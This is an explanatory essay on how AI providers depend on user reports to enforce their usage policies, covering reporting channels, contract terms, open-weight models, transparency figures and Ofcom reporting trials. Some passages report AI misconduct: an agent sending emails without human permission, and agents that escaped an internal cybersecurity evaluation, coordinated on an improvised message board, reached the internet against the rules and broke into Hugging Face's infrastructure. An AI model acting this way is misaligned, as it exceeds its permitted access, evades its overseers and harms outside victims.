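# User reports as a way of enforcing AI providers' rules

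## What it means to rely on users to report violations

Companies that provide AI models publish rules on what people may use them for, usually called usage policies or acceptable use policies. The terms of service or the model's licence make these rules legally binding on users. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct prohibited uses, including spam, harassment and malware. A violation is a use of a model that breaks the usage policy or the law. Providers look for violations themselves and also ask people to report any they come across, along with harmful or wrong answers from the models.

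Suppose a company sells recruitment software that runs on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review any AI recommendation to reject a job applicant before anyone acts on it, and the applicant must be told that AI was involved. The company discovers that a software update removed the review step, so for three months applicants have received rejections that no human reviewed. This breaks the policy, and quite possibly nobody outside the company knows. If the company tells Anthropic, it is making a self-report, which is a person's or organisation's report of their own violation.

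A third-party report concerns somebody else's violation. ChatGPT users can publish custom chatbots, which OpenAI calls GPTs, in a public store. A visitor might open one and find that it writes scam text messages impersonating a bank. The visitor has done nothing wrong and has probably lost nothing, but can click on the chatbot's name and report it.

In other cases the model is at fault and nobody has broken a rule. For example, someone asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller is safe to take with another medicine, and the chatbot gives a dose that would damage the liver. If the person presses the thumbs-down button and explains what was wrong, they are making an output report, meaning a report that the model itself produced something harmful or wrong.

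All of these depend on a person noticing something and choosing to tell the provider. In proactive detection, by contrast, the provider looks for violations itself, using investigators, software that matches files against known illegal ones, or classifiers (models that sort text, images or conversations into categories such as "violating" and "not violating"). At Anthropic, a Safeguards Team runs detection and monitoring, and safeguards in the products may also block an output in real time. Detection works at a scale no group of volunteers could match, but it needs access to the conversations. It also tends to find what somebody thought to look for, whereas a user can report a problem that nobody at the provider had imagined.

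### Where a report can go

The most visible channel is the button under a model's answer, which is mainly for output reports. Anthropic asks users to press thumbs-down or write to a safety email address when they believe an output is inaccurate, biased or harmful. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users press thumbs-down, select an issue and choose "Safety or Legal concern". Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* describes a "Bad response" button with an optional reason, "Offensive / Unsafe", and a separate menu item for legal complaints.

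These buttons take seconds to press, but using them can also involve sharing private information. Google requires users to sign in and collects the conversation along with their feedback, including uploaded files and personal content that Gemini drew from connected apps. Trained staff review the material, and Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. When someone reports a Gemini answer inside Google's office programs, Google also receives the documents and emails that served as context. A lawyer who gets a dangerous answer about a client's file would therefore have to weigh reporting it against the client's privacy. Students on school accounts can rate an answer but cannot add an explanation.

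An email takes more work and can carry more information. In *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, Anthropic asks for enough detail to replicate a safety issue and also welcomes complaints about safety mechanisms that get in a user's way. A separate form is for universal jailbreaks that draw out information related to biological threats. A universal jailbreak is a technique that consistently gets past a model's safety measures across many harmful queries. Submitting one is an output report, since it exposes a fault in the model, but the sender may also be reporting their own violation, because Anthropic prohibits jailbreaking without its prior authorization. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting faults within a stated scope, have to settle whether the testing is allowed before anyone will take part.

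Third-party reports usually go through a menu item or a web form, and the person has to identify what they are reporting. OpenAI lets people report conversations that others have published under a shared link, custom GPTs, advertisements in ChatGPT and posts in its forums. Its web form, *Report Content*, requires the address of the material if there is one. Anyone who thinks the material is illegal should explain why in detail and, if possible, name the law. They also attest that the information is truthful, accurate and complete. OpenAI keeps the report confidential and should confirm receipt, but warns that it may be unable to act if the report contains too little information.

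Anthropic's arrangement is similar, with a report button on shared conversations and a form for reporting content that breaks its policy or local law. Anthropic warns that it may stop processing notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. In EU law, a notice is a report of illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act. Google gives a milder caution to Gemini Notebook users, telling them that content they disagree with does not always break the rules. If a notebook is abusive, Google may limit who can view it, suspend access or delete it.

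The French company Mistral AI uses the same form for reports of harmful answers and of other people's content. Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* lists the form's fields: a category, the web address of the content, a description, the reason it breaks the law or the rules, the reporter's country, and the reporter's name and email address. Mistral waives the name and email only for child sexual abuse material. The web address is compulsory, which makes sense for a public page but is awkward for a private chat. On the form itself, *Report Content*, Mistral instructs users to share a private chat first, so a person who has just received a disturbing answer has to create a link to it before reporting it. By reporting, the user also grants Mistral the right to use the conversation to improve its services.

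The recruitment company would struggle to use any of these reporting pages. Its violation is a step missing from a process over three months, so there is no page to link to. On its form, OpenAI also promises to notify the content owner of any action taken, which implies that the owner and the reporter are different people. The company could write to a general address. In its *Usage Policy* (2025), Mistral AI asks people to report "any content or activity" that violates the policy, which, read literally, includes their own. But none of these reporting pages has a route meant for self-reports, and none promises leniency, a reduced penalty for those who report their own violation.

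### What business contracts require

A business customer often stands between the provider and the people who use the product. Anthropic requires a business with a public chatbot to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, but the business doesn't have to name Anthropic or Claude. A shopper who gets a harmful answer from a shop's chatbot may therefore not know whose rules apply, and any complaint will go to the shop. The provider will learn of the problem only if the shop passes the complaint on, so it matters whether the contract requires the shop to do so.

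Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* do not themselves require customers to volunteer violations of the usage policy. A customer must promptly notify Anthropic if it believes that someone has compromised its account or that the account is under a denial-of-service or similar attack. It must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information that support compliance with the policy. A customer that has violated the policy therefore has to answer if Anthropic asks, but may keep quiet until then. It has some reason to do so, because Anthropic may suspend a customer it reasonably believes to be violating the policy, and the customer must defend Anthropic against third parties' claims that arise from such use.

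OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 imposes an equally narrow duty on the customer, who must report unauthorized access to its account or to the services. If one of the customer's end users breaks the agreement, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that user, and may suspend the user itself if the customer is slow. This process assumes that OpenAI notices the violation first and tells the customer. OpenAI (2026) kept the duty to report unauthorized access in the terms it agreed for US government buyers.

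Two other companies' terms come closer to a reporting duty. In a version of its terms for US government customers, Google requires prompt notice of "any unauthorized use of, or access to, the Services", and the same sentence obliges the customer to prevent and terminate such use. This reads more naturally as a security clause about intruders, though "unauthorized use" could be stretched to cover an employee who uses the service for something Google prohibits. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which rents out models from several developers, requires a customer who learns of a violation by an end user to suspend that user's access immediately. That may be more useful than reporting the violation to the provider, but the customer can do it without telling AWS.

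### Models that run on other people's machines

When a customer uses a hosted model, the provider can detect violations without user reports. Every prompt passes through computers that the provider or its partner controls, so a classifier can read it and the provider can suspend the customer's account. Developers of open-weight models lose this ability when people download the weights, which are the numbers that training produces, and run the model on their own hardware without sending prompts back to the developer. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's sample released their main models this way while still prohibiting certain uses.

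Klyman found that developers of open-weight models have few ways of monitoring what people do with them. Their legal position is also weak, because the restrictions usually sit in a copyright licence and it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights. Cloud companies that host the models could in principle watch for violations on the developer's behalf, but Klyman found little evidence that they do. Open-weight developers nonetheless prohibited slightly more uses than closed ones, with an average of 24.5 against 20. This difference may mean little, since the spread within each group is much larger. But one of the explanations Klyman offers is that a prohibition has fewer downsides for a developer who cannot enforce it against individuals anyway.

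The remaining option is to ask people to report violations. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3, one of its open-weight models, ends by asking people to report "any violation of this Policy", as well as software bugs and other problems that could lead to a violation. Meta lists four places to send reports. Problems with the model go to a public issue tracker, and risky content it generated goes to a feedback form, so both invite output reports. Bugs and security concerns have their own page. Violations of the policy and unlicensed uses go to an email address. In practice, these are third-party reports, although "any violation" would include the sender's own. Meta repeated the clause in its policy for Llama 4.

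The clause is a request. Elsewhere in the same document, Meta requires developers to tell end users about known dangers in their AI systems, and it lists failure to report child sexual abuse material as a prohibited use. It places no comparable duty on anyone to inform Meta.

Suppose someone reports to Meta that a gang is running Llama on its own servers to produce scam messages. Meta had almost no other way to learn this, but it has no account to close, and the gang keeps its copy of the model. Open weights make the developer more dependent on third-party reports and less able to act on them. Reports about the model's outputs are more useful, because Meta can correct the fault in a later model, even though copies already in circulation won't change.

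The policy can still be useful despite these limits. Klyman expects companies to comply for fear of legal trouble, and most individuals don't want to generate prohibited content. Mistral AI has avoided the problem of unenforceable rules by excluding its open-source models, and products that run on a customer's or partner's infrastructure, from its usage policy. Misusing these would not violate the policy, so users would have no violation to report.

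### From a violation to a change

Relying on user reports for oversight works only if someone sees the violation and reports it, the report is correct, and the provider gives it proper attention and then acts on it, for example by closing an account, adding a rule or improving the model.

Losses along this chain multiply. In an invented example, people are in a position to recognise half of all violations, and the reporting rate, the share of witnessed violations that a witness reports, is a fifth. The provider recognises half of the valid reports as valid and acts on four fifths of those. The share of violations that leads to any change is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4%. A provider with flawless staff would still act on only 10% of violations, because nobody would have reported the rest.

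False reports do not cancel true ones, but they take time to review. The share of reports that concern real violations is called their precision. If a provider receives 1,000 reports in a day and their precision is 5%, it has to find 50 real violations among 950 other complaints. Triage, the sorting of reports by validity and urgency, becomes more important as precision falls.

When many people see a violation, a report can reach the provider even if most of them ignore it. If each visitor to the fake-bank chatbot has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is 63% after 100 visitors and over 99% after 500. In a private conversation, the user is the only person who sees the violation and, if it is deliberate, is also the person responsible for it.

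Relying on users to report violations also raises a question of fairness. Klyman argues that usage policies shift responsibility from the companies that build and distribute models to users, who are often badly placed to take it on. One of Klyman's examples is someone who turns to a chatbot while thinking of self-harm. That person probably wouldn't fill in a form to report the answer. But Klyman also points out that enforcement often requires close monitoring of what users type, which puts their privacy at risk. User reports carry less of that risk because they expose only the conversations that people choose to send.

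In its policy, Anthropic ties enforcement to its own detection and monitoring and asks for reports only about outputs, which implies that reports have a limited role. Open-weight developers can't monitor a model that people have downloaded, so oversight depends almost entirely on users reporting problems and those reports leading to changes. Whether reports can be enough on their own or can only supplement detection is an open question. The answer may differ for a violation by the company itself, a chatbot run by a stranger, and bad advice from a model.

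## Which violations a user is in a position to see

Report buttons suit social media because someone who posts a threat or a fake investment offer wants others to read it, and any of those readers can report it. A conversation with a model usually involves only one person, so if that person is misusing the model, no other user sees the violation and can report it.

When many people see a violation, someone will probably report it even if each person is reluctant to, as with the fake-bank chatbot. A better report button or a shorter form can make each witness more likely to report, but neither helps when the violation happens in a private conversation that no one else sees.

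People outside the conversation may still see what it produced. A scam message reaches its target, and a fake nude photograph reaches someone who knows the person in it. But the output often doesn't show which model was involved, so a witness may not know which provider to report it to.

| Violation or fault | Who could notice | When | Would they know the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons help sought in private | Only the person asking, unless they tell someone | During the conversation | The person asking would; others probably not |
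| Fraud | The target | When the message arrives, or after the money has gone | Rarely |
| Sexual deepfake of a real person | The person shown, or people who know them | Once the image circulates | Usually not, unless it carries a watermark |
| Harmful advice to a minor | The child; a parent or teacher who reads the chat | At once for the child, perhaps much later for an adult | Usually, in the provider's own app |
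| Public custom chatbot | Any visitor; the owner of an imitated brand | As soon as it is public | Yes |
| Employee's misuse of a company account | Colleagues and administrators | When they check logs or bills, or see the work | Usually |
| Agent's unrequested action | The user who set the task; whoever the action affects | When the user checks, or when the effects arrive | The user would; the other person often not |
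| Incident inside a laboratory | Staff and contractors; outsiders if the effects spread | From the first odd sign | Staff would; outsiders only after disclosure |

### Misuse in private

Nobody is likely to report a person who asks a model for help with a weapon. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* mentions six cases in which people tried to use Claude to develop software for conventional weapons, which include missiles, armed drones and bombs. Three cases were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The users wanted the help, and any colleagues who knew about it were presumably working on the same weapon. The cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic credits its own threat intelligence team with finding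 them.

A provider can also detect violations itself if it can read the conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that flag chats that may concern violence. Human reviewers then look at the context, because software can detect a worrying signal without identifying the intent. OpenAI may ban the user and refers some cases to the police. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for queries to its Fable model so that it can detect misuse. If the user runs an open-weight model at home, the provider can't see the conversation, so only the user is in a position to notice a violation.

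Many fraud victims would be glad to complain, but they see only the scam, not the model behind it. Anthropic's cases include a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud their users. Someone who lost money to one of these would know the app's name and might go to the app store, the bank or the police, but would have no obvious reason to suspect that Claude was involved.

Some victims of other crimes notice nothing. Anthropic describes a group, which it links to Russian espionage, that took over people's WhatsApp accounts, copied their conversations, and suppressed read receipts so that the victims would not notice.

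The person shown in a sexual deepfake, a fabricated sexual image or video of a real person, has a strong reason to report it but may be the last to find out. The image usually doesn't show which tool produced it. A watermark can help. According to *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, at least one companion app, Nomi, reported using watermarks in its free version. Even with a watermark, the victim may have only the image, and the provider still needs to find the account that made it. Complaining to the website where the image is circulating is probably quicker and may get it taken down, but it doesn't stop the person who made it from making another.

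### Bad advice and public chatbots

When a model harms the person using it, the victim is also the witness. Many of these users are children. In a survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, eSafety found that 79% had used an AI assistant or companion. Of those, a third had sought advice about their physical health and a fifth about their mental health. A child who gets dangerous advice sees it at once and probably knows which app it came from, but may not realise that it is dangerous. A parent might realise this, but will often see the conversation only if the child shows it to them or after something has gone wrong.

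Adults who look for harmful answers can recognise them more easily. For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers used a ChatGPT account set up as a 13-year-old's and sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful answers. Their criteria for harm included answers that could enable self-harm, suicide or an eating disorder, or that presented these as normal. The reports show that an outsider can document this kind of fault, but not that a 13-year-old would have reported it.

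Public custom chatbots are the AI providers' closest equivalent to social media posts. On Character.AI, users create characters for others to talk to, and Futurism found that some characters had thousands or even millions of chats before the company removed them. Character.AI told Futurism that it removes characters proactively and in response to user reports.

Outsiders can find these characters too. Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter over chatbots based on Disney characters, and Character.AI took them down, according to the OECD's *Disney Forces Character.AI to Remove Infringing Chatbots After Reports of Harm* (2025). The letter cited copyright and damage to the brand. Some of the chatbots had also reportedly behaved in sexually exploitative ways towards children. Disney knew which company to write to because the characters were on Character.AI's website.

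eSafety also required four companion services to say how many reports they had received worldwide that they confirmed as violations of their terms. Between July and September 2025, Character.AI had 3,164 such reports about pornography, 1,527 about child sexual exploitation and abuse, and 642 about self-harm. Nomi, which does not let users share their characters, had four in all.

The contrast fits the idea that reports depend on other people seeing the content, but it is weak evidence. Character.AI has far more users than Nomi, at least among Australian children, 5% of whom had tried it, compared with 0.3% for Nomi. Nomi could also have confirmed fewer reports because it had only seven staff, none of them dedicated to safety, and because its terms did not specifically prohibit some of the material in question. At Chub AI, another of the four services, all 47 confirmed reports were about drawings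 and came from trusted flaggers, who are people or organisations with recognised expertise in harmful content.

Even for public chatbots, users may not be the first to notice a violation. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes automated checks on custom GPTs. In its account of moderation in 2024, OpenAI said it can catch violations when a creator first makes a GPT shareable and again when the creator submits it to the public store. It also runs classifiers to find store entries that may be impersonating known brands. The fake-bank chatbot might therefore never reach a visitor. Visitors' reports would matter more for a chatbot that has an innocent description but asks for card details ten messages into a conversation.

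### Workplaces, agents and laboratories

An employee who misuses a company account leaves traces that others can find. A colleague may recognise the work, or an administrator may look into an unusually large bill. At the recruitment company from the previous section, anyone who knew the hiring process could have spotted that nobody was reviewing rejections. They would probably know which product the company used, though that product may involve two providers. For example, companies can use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, where classifiers check prompts and outputs for harmful content and feed a system that looks for patterns of abuse, according to Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*.

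The owner of an account can also be slow to notice an intruder. Anthropic describes attackers who stole AI access keys, which work like passwords for software, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The customer has a contractual duty to report a compromised account, but can't do so before noticing the compromise.

Users may not be watching when an agent, a model that carries out tasks such as sending emails or running code, does something wrong. SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing* mentions rare instances in which Claude Opus 4.6 sent emails without human permission while completing tasks. A user might find such an email in the sent folder or hear about it from a colleague. The recipient would see the user's address and might not know that an agent wrote the message.

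A much more serious case in July 2026 had both an outside victim and witnesses inside a laboratory. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its staff analysed a log of more than 17,000 events. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it still did not know which model was responsible, or whether that model was hosted or open-weight. Hugging Face reported the incident to the police. It had detailed evidence of what the agents had done but could not tell which provider to send it to.

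The agents were OpenAI's and had escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company had not released, so no customer could have seen it. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to the break-in the next day, but people at the company had seen warning signs much earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board around May 26, and saw agents getting internet access against the rules. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious network activity. They traced it to an evaluation in which agents were using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

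OpenAI took the compromised server offline on July 5 after another alert, and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. Agents reached the public internet again on July 8. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. So informed witnesses existed about six weeks before the break-in, and they knew whose model it was. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

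Staff and contractors may also be unable to see a failure in the systems they use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. Contractors who asked about other subjects would have had no sign that the classifiers were not running. Someone who asked for help with a biological weapon might have found out, but would have been unlikely to report it.

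### What providers disclose about how they find violations

If user reports prompted a large share of enforcement, providers' own figures should show it. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, but doesn't say how many of those bans followed a user's report. The grounds for the bans include breaches of its usage policy, its consumer and commercial terms, and its rules on which regions it serves. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by ground, so it is not a count of people who tried to do something dangerous.

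The latest total is unusual compared with the figures in Anthropic (2025) for late 2024 and in later editions for each half of 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
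| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold from one half-year to the next. Anthropic doesn't explain the rise, but a change in automated enforcement seems a likelier cause than users suddenly becoming eight times as willing to report each other. Other users mostly can't check for breaches of the regional rules, but Anthropic can. The larger share of successful appeals suggests that mistaken bans may have become more common too, although people who appeal are not a random sample of those banned.

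The child-safety figures are more detailed about detection. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. File matching accounted for 12,614 of them, and a classifier that looks for uncatalogued material accounted for another 2,018. A further 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers. The listed categories do not account for the remaining 254.

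If these labels are accurate, automated detection produced at least 97% of the reports, and users could have prompted at most 447, or about 3%. But file matching relies on a catalogue of images that someone has already identified, and no equivalent exists for a newly written scam or a conversation that encourages a teenager to stop eating.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives a larger total, 126,597 reports to the same organisation for January to June 2026, but does not divide it by method of detection. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists proactive detection, user reports and human review as ways of monitoring its services, but gives no numbers for them. Some social media companies publish a proactive rate, which is the share of the content they acted on that they found before anyone reported it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives one on these pages.

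In its research on cyber misuse, Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking the cyber-related parts of its policy between March 2025 and March 2026. It says its automated safeguards and investigators identified them, and does not mention user reports. This is only weak evidence that user reports played no part, since an investigator may have started from an outside tip.

European law seems to be a better source. The DSA requires online services to publish moderation figures, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) prescribes the spreadsheets they must use. One sheet records how many notices a company received and how many actions followed. Another covers measures taken on the provider's own initiative, which sounds like a count of proactive detection.

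A measure counts as own-initiative if neither an order from a national authority nor an Article 16 notice came before it. If a user flags a chatbot for breaking the usage policy, without using the Article 16 process for illegal content, and the provider removes the chatbot, the removal can count as the provider's own initiative even though a user prompted it.

OpenAI appears to count some user reports as notices, while others may have led to measures it classes as own-initiative. It doesn't explain how it divides them. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions user reports when it explains the sheet for notices, but it also describes own-initiative measures as reflecting "both proactive and reactive enforcement". OpenAI's account for 2024 discussed user reports and other outside reports under the heading of own-initiative moderation.

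The Commission's template partly addresses this with a column for measures that followed solely automated detection. If a provider lists 1,000 own-initiative measures and puts 700 of them in this column, the other 300 might all have started with its investigators, all with user reports, or with any mixture of the two. OpenAI also counts two measures when it removes a GPT and closes its creator's account, and it classes warnings as suspensions of the service, so a share of its measures can't be read as a share of violations.

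A completed notice sheet can still establish the minimum number of actions that outsiders prompted, because it records those that followed formal notices. Anthropic's figures would cover only part of its service, however, since its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) applies to the features of Claude.ai that fall within the DSA, from May to December 2025. The company describes a "dual-pillar framework" of proactive detection and user reporting for these features, but its summary of what the data include mentions its detection systems and its search provider's blocking of web addresses, and not user reports.

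More moderation data will be published. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* explains that ChatGPT became subject to extra DSA duties in August 2026, with four months to comply. The largest services have to publish moderation data twice a year instead of once, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). Publishing the same categories more often won't separate user reports from detection, but adding a column for measures that followed any user report, formal or not, would.

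### Who would be willing to report

Users are most willing to report violations in an AI's output. They were present, normally know the product and usually have nothing to fear from the provider. These reports work best when the harm is obvious and unwelcome, such as an abusive reply, sexual content that a teenager didn't ask for, or an email that an agent sent without permission. They work badly when the user cannot tell that anything is wrong. For example, someone who asks about painkillers because they don't know the safe dose is unlikely to recognise a dangerous one. Users who wanted a harmful answer also have no reason to report it.

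The third parties who see violations and are willing to report them are mainly visitors to public chatbots, readers of shared conversations and colleagues. Victims of fraud and deepfakes are often willing too, but a provider will probably hear from them only if a bank, a website or the police can work out which model was involved and pass the complaint on. An AI company's staff can report what happens inside the company, but they need a channel that reaches someone with the authority to act.

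A user reporting their own violation knows what happened and usually knows which provider to tell. But a deliberate violator won't want to report it, because that would invite a ban. Self-reports are more likely from organisations like the recruitment company, where the person who discovers the violation may not have caused it or wanted it. At the other extreme, when someone secretly seeks help with a biological weapon, no bystander can report the request and the violator won't, so the provider has to detect it.

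## How often people report what they see

Many people who see something harmful online don't report it, even when they have no reason to hide it. Most of the evidence comes from social media and video platforms. Researchers know much less about how often chatbot users report harmful answers.

### What people say they do

According to *Nudging users to report potentially harmful online content* (2023), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, six in ten internet users had come across at least one potentially harmful item in the previous four weeks, but only two in ten said they had reported the last one they saw. Ofcom's *Just one in six young people flag harmful content online* (2022) puts the share who reported at 17% among people aged 13 to 24, based on a UK survey of 6,640 people aged 13 to 85.

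Ofcom counted anything potentially harmful, so these figures are not quite reporting rates for violations. Young people most often mentioned offensive or "bad" language (28%) and misinformation (23%), and a fifth mentioned unwelcome friend or follow requests. Much of this probably broke no rule, so some people were right not to report it.

The rate also depends heavily on the type of harm. Internet Matters' *Understanding & improving how children report online harm* (2025) describes a survey of 1,000 UK children aged 9 to 17. Of these, 71% had experienced harm online, and 36% of those had reported it to the platform. More than half of the children who had experienced scams or bullying from strangers had reported it. The rate was 30% for content about self-harm and suicide, 23% for misinformation, and 19% for content about dangerous eating habits.

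Children in the organisation's focus group said they were more likely to report something that affected them, their friends or their family. That is a problem for AI providers because a chatbot's harmful answers are often information or advice, which children seem less inclined to report than an attack. Serious content can also go unreported. The survey's lowest reporting rate, 17%, was for nude or semi-nude images of another child.

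Ofcom's figures for children are much lower. In *From apps to AI search*, 11% of those aged 11 to 17 who had met harmful content said they had reported it. That survey came before the child-safety rules that took effect in July 2025. In November and December 2025, the figure was 12%, according to Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report* (2026). Nearly half of the children had ignored the content or scrolled past it, and 15% had told an adult.

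Internet Matters probably found a higher reporting rate than Ofcom (36% against 12%) because the two surveys asked different questions. Internet Matters asked whether children had ever reported the harms they had experienced, while Ofcom asked what they did about one particular encounter in the past four weeks. A child who reports 12% of harmful items has a 40% chance of having reported at least one after encountering four. Both surveys could therefore be right, but Ofcom's comes closer to measuring the share of incidents that witnesses report.

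### Why people stay silent

In Ofcom's 2022 survey, the main reason young people gave for not reporting was that they saw no need to do anything (29%). Another 21% thought it would make no difference, and 12% didn't know what to do or whom to tell. Ofcom later added that some people feel reporting is somebody else's responsibility.

Survey findings differ on how much not knowing how to report keeps children from doing it. In late 2025, "I didn't know how to" was the most common reason children gave Ofcom for not reporting, at 27%, even though 87% had heard of reporting tools. Internet Matters concluded that not knowing how wasn't the main obstacle, because most children said they could report on the platforms they used. On Instagram, for example, 67% knew how to report and 82% knew how to block someone. But children may know that a report button exists and still fail to find it when they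 need it. In the same survey, 35% said reporting took too many steps and 31% didn't understand the categories.

About four in ten children also agreed that platforms don't respond to reports or take too long. That view may be too pessimistic, since 66% of the children who had reported something were happy with the outcome. But those children may have had clearer cases, or more faith in the process to begin with.

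Some children fear that the person they report will find out, especially if it is someone from school. This could be one reason why only 31% of those bullied by people they knew had reported it, compared with 55% of those bullied by strangers. An employee who sees a colleague misusing a company's AI account may have the same fear. Users who report a chatbot's answer aren't reporting a person who might retaliate, but they do have to show the provider the conversation.

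People can't always explain why they didn't report something. A 17-year-old who had seen footage of a fatal shooting on TikTok told Ofcom, "I didn't think to report the video, I'm not sure why". An experiment can avoid this problem by changing the reporting tools and counting the reports.

### Ofcom's trial of buttons and prompts

*Ofcom online trials* (Ratajczak, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a randomised trial that Ofcom commissioned from the research company Kantar Public. In January 2022, 2,400 UK adults who had used a video-sharing platform in the past year tried a mock one. Each participant browsed six clips in random order. Three were harmless: a recipe for vegan pancakes, a rocket booster landing and a piece on celebrity break-ups. The other three were legal but potentially harmful, and showed vaccine misinformation, a racist incident on the London Underground and a homophobic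 speech.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four designs, with about 600 people in each:

- The control group had a typical layout, in which the report option appeared only after a click on a "…" menu. Only 2% of participants reported at least one of the harmful clips.
- A second group had a visible flag next to the like and share buttons, and 6% reported.
- A third group had the flag and also a prompt. Anyone who disliked a clip or commented on it saw a message asking whether they wanted to report it too. In this group, 22% reported.
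- The last group had the flag, the prompt and a shorter, simpler list of reasons for reporting. The result was 21%, which was not significantly different from 22%.

These percentages count people who reported anything at all. In the third group, which had the most effective design, 11% of participants reported one harmful clip, 7% reported two and 4% reported all three. Participants in this group therefore reported about 12% of the harmful clips they were shown.

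Not knowing how to report probably doesn't explain the lack of reports in the control group, because every participant saw a labelled picture of the controls before the trial and could practise on a training video. Participants were not indifferent to the harmful clips either, since between 23% and 27% of responses to each were dislikes. People used the easiest button available to express disapproval, and the prompt appeared just as they pressed it.

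The simpler list may have produced more useful reports, though it didn't produce more of them. After the main trial, the researchers asked everyone to report a clip of children fighting. Their regression results imply that 12% of the control group submitted a report in an acceptable category, as did 22% of the group with the flag and prompt and 48% of the group with the simpler list. Part of this gain could be because a shorter list has fewer wrong answers.

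Ofcom says the extra reports did not make reporting less accurate. Each of the first three groups reported neutral clips only twice, and the fourth did so 12 times. Ratajczak and colleagues considered these numbers too small to compare. The test was also easy, because hardly anyone has a motive to report a neutral clip such as a pancake recipe. The trial doesn't show what would happen with borderline content or with users who report things they merely dislike.

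Ofcom also cautions that participants may have reported clips because they thought they should. A consent screen had warned them that they might see violence, extreme views or harmful content. A wish to please the researchers could have raised reporting in every group, but the prompt may have strengthened that wish by hinting at what the researchers wanted. The trial lasted one session, so it couldn't show whether people would start to ignore a prompt they saw every day. On the other hand, the researchers left out clips about suicide and self-harm for ethical reasons, and participants might have reported worse clips more often.

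The prompt's effect is large enough that it would probably persist despite some of these problems, but I would not expect an elevenfold increase on a real platform.

 

Most participants agreed afterwards that they would report potentially harmful videos in future, although most had just watched three and reported none. This suggests that surveys can overstate how often people report what they see.

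### Ofcom's trial of tutorials

Ofcom's *Boosting users' safety online* (2023) describes a later experiment that tested whether teaching people to use a platform's controls would increase reporting. The trial, run in March 2023 with 2,862 UK participants, again used a mock platform with three neutral and three potentially harmful clips. Some participants received no tutorial, while others got a few annotated screens, a short video, or an interactive lesson in which they practised each function. The tutorials gave reporting no more emphasis than liking, sharing or commenting.

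Without a tutorial, 4% of participants reported at least one harmful clip, compared with 9% after the annotated screens, 16% after the video and 23% after the interactive lesson. Reports of neutral clips did not rise significantly. But the interactive lesson took more than three minutes, while the annotated screens took a median of 19 seconds. Participants also couldn't skip the tutorials, which many people would do on a real service.

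Ofcom then told participants to report a particular clip, while leaving them the option of skipping it. Only 41% of those without a tutorial completed the report, compared with 60% after the interactive lesson. Those who skipped the clip gave a reason. If these reasons hold for everyone who did not report, the results for all participants look roughly like this:

| Outcome when told to report | No tutorial | Interactive tutorial |
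|---|---|---|
| Completed the report | 41% | 60% |
| Did not know how | 24% | 8% |
| Did not want to | 12% | 10% |
| Thought it took too much time | 7% | 6% |
| Other reason | 17% | 16% |

Almost all of the improvement came from people learning how to report. The share who were unwilling to report, or who thought reporting took too long, barely changed. A tutorial can therefore help people who want to report but don't know how, but it does little for the others.

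### What carries over to chatbots

The closest evidence from chatbots is about how often users rate responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers who used Google's internal coding assistant between March and May 2025. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and 2% of conversations had at least one rating.

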